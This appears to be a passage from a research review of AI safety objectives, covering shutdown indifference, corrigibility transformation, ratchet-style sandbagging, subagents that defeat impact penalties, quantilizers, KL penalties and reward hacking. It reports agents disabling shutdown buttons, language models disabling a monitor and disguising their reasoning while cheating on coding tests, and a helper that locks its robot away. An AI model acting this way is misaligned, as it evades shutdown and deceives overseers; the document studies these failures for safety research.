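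An indifferent agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Holtman's agent gave up production to improve its assembly line just before a press it had predicted exactly, and never used the improvement. Any small side benefit can also lead an indifferent agent to disable or press the button. Holtman's agent did so when it raised that step's production by 1%, but not when it lowered production by 1%. Carey makes the same objection using a system that can avoid its button and reuse the button's parts.

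*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It scores each plan twice, once as if an outsider had ordered the system to continue and once as if the order had been to stop, and adds the results. This method uses no compensatory reward, so there is none to get wrong or inflate. In the coin example, the arm is useless because the coin still lands heads half the time when the order is to continue. Disobedient machines now lower the second score by 1,000 points. But the system still has no reason to give people the information they need to decide when to stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids a compensatory reward, by ranking the system's objectives and putting the task last, after requirements such as keeping the switch accessible.

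### When good results raise the target

Economists have long studied workers who influence their own reference value. If a manager raises the target after a good year, a worker who does well now makes next year's bonus harder to earn. Martin Weitzman analysed this "ratchet effect" in 1980. Suppose a worker earns a bonus for each unit above a target, and the manager adds a share λ of any excess to the next target. If the worker discounts future income at an interest rate r, the real incentive to produce one more unit is

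bonus × r / (r + λ).

If the bonus is 1 per unit and λ is one half, an extra unit earns 1 now but raises the following targets by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%, these increases cost the worker 0.82. The extra unit is worth only 0.18, so the worker should hold back if producing it takes more effort than that. A worker who didn't discount would gain nothing from it.

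The sociologist Donald Roy described such behaviour in 1952, after working for most of a year in an American machine shop that paid by the piece. Workers limited the output they reported to about $1.25 an hour, even on jobs where they could have earned more. One told Roy that reporting $1.50 would bring in the time-study staff, who would cut the piece rate for the job in half.

An AI system has the same incentive if its training adds up scores over a period in which its results change the benchmark. Suppose a system can return 10 in every episode and its score is its improvement on the previous episode, with negative scores rounded up to zero. Over six episodes, starting from a benchmark of 0, it scores 10 in total by returning 10 every time and 30 by alternating between 10 and 0. Without the rounding, alternating would score 0 and returning 10 every time would still score 10, so the rounding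 reverses the ranking. Giving a fixed bonus for each new record has a similar flaw, because the system scores highest by improving in the smallest possible steps.

If training scores each episode separately, the score excludes any effect on later benchmarks, so this incentive disappears. Researchers have also studied whether language models deliberately underperform during training for other reasons, such as to avoid changes to their behaviour.

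### Gaining from another agent's weakness

A system has more trouble influencing a second agent's return than its own record. PAIRED uses the return of a second agent, the antagonist, in place of the optimum. If the antagonist scores 8 in a maze and the agent in training scores 5, the estimated regret is 3. The antagonist and the adversary that built the maze each receive 3, and the agent in training receives −3. If the antagonist's score fell to 5, the reward of the agent in training would rise to 0 without it learning anything.

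Neither solver can exploit this directly, because they attempt the maze separately. Each one's score depends on the other's return, but it can't change that return, so it can gain only by playing better. If a designer put both in the same maze at once, the protagonist could gain by blocking the antagonist as well as by making progress. Gao and colleagues found this tournament incentive in language-model training, where an answer can gain by lowering the rewards of others in its group.

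The adversary influences both solvers, but it gains only from weaknesses that the antagonist doesn't share. Dennis and colleagues explain that this favours the easiest maze that the agent in training fails, because the antagonist earns more when it finishes quickly. An adversary rewarded only for low returns built mazes with unreachable goals. The same kind of adversary also drove a simulated hopping robot's reward to zero once it could push on the joints at full strength, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible.

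### A helper that defeats the do-nothing comparison

Impact penalties are open to a different kind of manipulation. In a series of blog posts in 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that a system could escape them by building a helper, usually called a subagent. For example, a robot trained with attainable utility preservation is penalised for changes in its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. If its values for those goals add up to 20 when it does nothing, and an obedient helper would raise them to 50, the penalty would count the gain of 30.

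The robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper that carries out the robot's task but ignores its later orders. If the robot's values would still rise, the helper can hold the robot back, for instance by locking it in a room, until they add up to 20 again and the measured impact is zero. At every later step, the penalty compares what the robot does with what would happen if it did nothing. The helper keeps working in both cases, so any vases it breaks cancel out.

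Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted solves only part of the problem. The helper doesn't exist in that world, so a penalty based on the state of the room would count the broken vases. But a penalty based on the robot's own abilities would still miss them if the helper kept those abilities at the same level as in that world. A designer could count the helper's abilities as the robot's, but would first have to define "helper" to include a custom-built machine and exclude an ordinary tool or a colleague.

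The argument assumes a robot skilled enough to build a precise helper without incurring large penalties. Researchers tested these penalties in small grid worlds where agents couldn't build such a helper, so good results there don't answer the objection.

### Keeping the reference value out of reach

One defence is to fix the comparison before the system acts, which *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* does by contract. Each risky action has a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, and the agent's operator can't choose a different default after seeing the charge. The agent also can't save money by splitting an action into smaller ones, because each action costs the increase it causes in Φ(E), the total charge for an exposure of E. For example, ten payments of $1,000 cost the same in total as one of $10,000.

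This protection covers only exposure that the insurer counts together. An operator might still save money by spreading payments across several companies or routing them through other agents, a commercial version of the subagent objection. The contract therefore needs rules for counting the activities of related parties together.

Outsiders can also calculate the reference value. Armstrong says an AI would be much better than people at working out which possible worlds to compare, but that leaving this to the AI could be dangerous. People with a cruder version of its reward function could at least check that the two sides balance. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues took a related approach in 2025 with MONA, which trains a system on a person's forecast of the value of each step. A system may still be able to mislead the forecaster, so the independence of an outside estimate depends on how independent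 the evidence behind it is.

A third defence applies when one neural network produces both the behaviour and the reference value. Suppose the network earns 6 and predicts a best possible return of 10, so its score is −4. Training could raise the score to −2 by lowering the prediction to 8. Developers prevent this by treating the prediction as a constant when they calculate the update, which is called stopping the gradient. Training can then raise the score only by changing the behaviour.

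Stopping the gradient through the reference value doesn't prevent a system's actions from changing that value. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when high scores follow them, whatever the reason for the scores. If an action lowers a later reference value, by keeping the best recorded outcome low or by feeding misleading data to the prediction network, the resulting higher score reinforces that action.

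### Scoring a choice before it takes effect

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, closes this route by scoring each action after the system chooses it and before it has any effect. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts shutdown or correction and one that refuses it. The score is

predicted value of the action if the system refuses + δ if it accepts,

where δ is a small bonus. The system maximises this immediate score alone, so it gains nothing from changing a later prediction.

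Suppose a direct route is worth 10 if the system refuses shutdown, and a detour to disable the button is worth 9. Accepting shutdown on the direct route scores 10 + δ, the highest available score. The system uses the same prediction for an action whether it accepts or refuses shutdown, so accepting scores exactly δ more even if the prediction is wrong. The system also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it receives δ for being willing to accept one, whether or not the order comes. Errors still matter when they differ between actions. If the system overrated the detour by more than 1 point, it would disable the button. If it could disable the button without losing any value, doing so would tie with the direct route.

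Hudson tested the method in a grid world where an agent had to cross a tile that usually triggered a legitimate shutdown order. In the two layouts where that tile was active, agents trained with the new score accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs. Agents trained in four other ways, including with a fixed reward of 2 or 128 for shutting down, did so in fewer than 10%. Agents that had no option to refuse disabled the legitimate switch in 63% and 80% of runs. In a second test, where agents gathered fruit, those given a large fixed reward for accepting a correction passed up ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger the correction.

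Hudson also described the new goal to three language models in a prompt, without training them on it. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the new goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, because the new goal changes how a system responds to correction but not the original task.

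## Can a safety objective do without the optimum?

A designer who can't estimate the best achievable outcome may not need to. The system could aim for a result that is good enough, or stay close to behaviour that people already trust. The designer then has to estimate something else, but people can often observe it.

### Aiming at a target inside the achievable range

An agent that only has to do well enough is called a satisficer. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summary of work by Jessica Taylor, raises the objection that a satisficer might still maximise, or build something that does, because maximising is a very effective way to do well enough.

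*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a target with upper and lower limits. Suppose the agent's average total has to fall between 5 and 7. It can take action X, which leads to an average between 0 and 5 depending on what it does later, or action Y, which leads to one between 8 and 10.

1. The agent picks any action it likes, say X, and shifts the target just far enough to fit X's range. The target after X is 3 to 5.
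2. It picks another action on the opposite side of the target, here Y, and shifts the target up to 8 to 10.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that restore the original target. Taking X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time gives an average of 5 to 7.
4. It passes the new target on to the next state. Suppose X leads with equal probability to a state with a range of 0 to 8 or one with a range of 0 to 2. The middle of the target after X is 4, which is 80% of the way up X's range. The new targets are therefore centred 80% of the way up each state's range, at 6.4 and 1.6. The first becomes 5.4 to 7.4. The second would be 0.6 to 2.6, but the state's maximum is 2, so the agent shrinks it to 1.2 to 2.

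The two new targets average 3.3 to 4.7, which lies inside 3 to 5, so the original promise still holds. The free choice in step 1 can also take other safety criteria into account, such as preferring actions with predictable results. Dima and colleagues also advise against maximising those criteria.

The proof does not require the optimum. Each range runs from the minimum value to the maximum, but the proof also works with the values of any two policies, as long as the range between them overlaps the target. A designer could use one policy that averages 4 and another that averages 8, and never learn that 10 was possible. The only effect of a range that is too narrow is that the agent turns down some targets it could have met.

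A range that is too wide does more harm. If X can actually lead to at most 2, the agent still takes it 60% of the time. If it averages 9 after Y, its overall average is at most 4.8, just below the target. After taking X, it also has to maximise to get as close to the target as it can, which the design was meant to prevent. However, the loss is roughly proportional to the error. The agent also has no reason to take a bad gamble, because the target applies to its average rather than its chance of reaching some score. The guarantee assumes a correct model of the environment. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary, though encouraging, results for ranges learned from experience.

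### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It needs a ranking, but no estimate of the best possible outcome.

Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Expected harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose people cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer would cause one at most once in 1,000 decisions with q at 0.1, and at most once in 100 with q at 0.01. A maximiser would cause one every time if the disastrous action had the highest estimated value.

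That bound applies to a single decision. Quantilizing three decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many steps.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how the guarantee depends on q. Let k be the average amount by which the stated score overstates true performance in the trusted demonstrations because of what it leaves out. If the score never understates true performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. The table uses invented scores and a k of 0.2.

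| Behaviour | Average stated score | Largest hidden cost, k/q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations (q = 1) | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| q = 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| q = 0.01 | 9 | 20 | −11 |

The designer therefore has to estimate k, and an estimate that is too low tends to lead to a q that is too small. If the score may also leave out benefits of any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

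Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. In the hopping game, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than imitation. A quantilizer trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations only approximates the one in the theorem.

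### Penalising departure from a trusted policy

Developers of language models often use a softer restriction, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. In theory, the best model under this penalty gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

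This kind of training has no fixed limit, like a quantilizer's 1/q, on how much it can multiply the probability of a bad output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses an automated judge that wrongly prefers a rare kind of bad output. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad and the judge overrates it by 10/β. Training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, or about 22,000, so 96% of outputs end up bad. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would keep the share at or below 1%.

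Checking the judge against experts may not reveal the problem, because 100 ordinary outputs have less than a 10% chance of including a bad one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask experts to label outputs that training might make common if the judge were somewhat different. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking (high scores for bad work), while correcting it with labels on ordinary outputs did not.

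The trusted policy may itself be an estimate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a model trained to imitate people has to give some probability to things they would never do, because it can't rule them out. An agent can then seek those things out while keeping its KL divergence from the model small. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, and 10 nats is enough to make an event with a 1 in 22,000 chance certain.

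The teacher learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. It used most of the budget to start this pattern and almost none to continue it, so longer conversations didn't help. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has such a teacher, so the agent probably stayed close to the imitative model while moving far from the people that model imitated. Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of those people would give it, and asks a person for help when the models disagree. This restores the guarantee in theory, but they leave a practical version as an open problem.

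Other evidence on the penalty is mixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but that a reward model trained to give cautious scores worked better without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent language-model training leaves the penalty out.

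A penalty can also apply to the situations the agent gets into. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the flawed reward and the true one have a correlation of r under the trusted policy's behaviour. With both rewards rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, they prove that the true improvement is at least

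rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²),

where G is the gain in the flawed reward and D measures how much the agent's situations and actions differ from the trusted policy's. If r is 0.8 and G is 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 when D is 2. When D is 5, it is −0.4, so the agent may have become worse than the policy it started from. In five environments, training against this worst case gave better worst-case returns than an earlier penalty called ORPO. The designer has to estimate r without observing the true reward, and a correlation measured on familiar behaviour says nothing about situations that the trusted policy never visits.

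### Returning to a known policy where data are thin

Safe policy improvement applies when a system has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't experiment. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears fewer than N times, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the old one did. It shifts the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is then no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

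ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × log(2SA × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and the estimated gain is how much better the new policy looks in the records.

*More for Less* (2023) rearranges this formula to find the N that a given ζ requires. On a 5-by-5 grid with four actions, a ζ of 0.1 requires about 33 million records of each action in each state. This figure ignores the estimated gain and assumes returns between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence. In practice, designers choose a much smaller N by trial, which gives up most of the formal guarantee.

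The method still worked well with small values of N. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and measured the result, and they repeated this 100,000 times. On randomly generated problems, the method beat the existing algorithms on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that could also drop rarely recorded actions was even safer in most tests, although it had no guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for cases where the designer doesn't know the old policy and has to infer it from the records.

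"Safe" here means only "not much worse than before". Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that blocks an action if it makes an unsafe state too likely in the worst case consistent with the data. The shield improved average and worst-case results in most of their tests, especially with little data. The designer has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

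### Telling a disappointing result from a harmful one

The old policy's value is a useful baseline for measuring improvement, but neither it nor regret shows whether a system does harm. Marklund and colleagues reject the optimum as a standard for this reason. They also reject the worst achievable value, because that is what a capable agent trying to do harm would achieve. They are concerned with an agent that causes a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

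One proposal replaces the optimum with two reference values. The baseline value, which assumes that nobody deploys the agent, separates benefit from harm. Even a robot that breaks one vase falls below it, so the proposal uses a second value to measure how bad the harm is. This orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution over events that the shortest computer program can describe, chosen independently of people's preferences. In Minecraft, such a program might fill every cell at random or leave nothing but air. Either would erase a city that a player had built, but the result would still be better than the worst case, a world full of structures the player detests.

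A performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one good location and one bad one. People have already moved the world near the good location and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from past progress and 3.7 from future progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to people's wishes is as likely to be near the bad location as the good one. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. The definition averages over everything the designer is unsure about, including the designer's own preferences, so it applies to a way of building agents rather than to a single accident.

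Marklund and colleagues offer the definition for theoretical analysis. To use it on a real system, a designer would have to estimate both values. To estimate the baseline value, the designer could run a trial that deploys the system in some hospitals and not others, then compare the results. This works only if the system doesn't affect the hospitals without it and the harm is small enough to risk in a trial. An agent that acts at random is easier to measure, but Marklund and colleagues reject it as a substitute because random actions that would barely affect a Minecraft city could be disastrous elsewhere.

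The orthogonal value is harder to estimate. A designer could generate random Minecraft worlds and ask people to rate them, but nobody has a list of all possible states of the real world to sample from. No general procedure can find the shortest program, although Marklund and colleagues argue that any very simple program would be enough.

Errors in the two values have different effects. If the designer puts the orthogonal value in the grid at −10 instead of 0, the agent that achieves 3.9 still looks harmful, but 0.22-catastrophic instead of 0.5-catastrophic. If the designer puts the baseline value at 3 instead of 7.8, the same agent looks like an improvement.

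### What a lower standard lets through

The mouse that always runs to the corner illustrates why a safety objective might keep the optimum. In a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse earns nothing, the same as if no mouse had been released. It never falls below this baseline, so a designer who checked only for harm would accept it. Training to minimize worst-case regret would rule it out, given a good enough estimate of the best achievable return.

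Trusted behaviour can have the same flaw. If the old policy runs to the corner instead of to the cheese, and the records contain few other moves, safe policy improvement will copy it and still fully meet its guarantee of doing no worse than that policy. A quantilizer based on demonstrations also can't reach the cheese if it isn't reached in any of them.

Staying close to a trusted policy can also prevent a system from learning the best one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares penalties like ORPO with a method that needs no trusted policy. This method forecasts the behaviour each training update would lead to and filters out updates on that basis. It reached the optimal return in tests where the penalties often could not both prevent reward hacking and let the agent learn the optimal policy.
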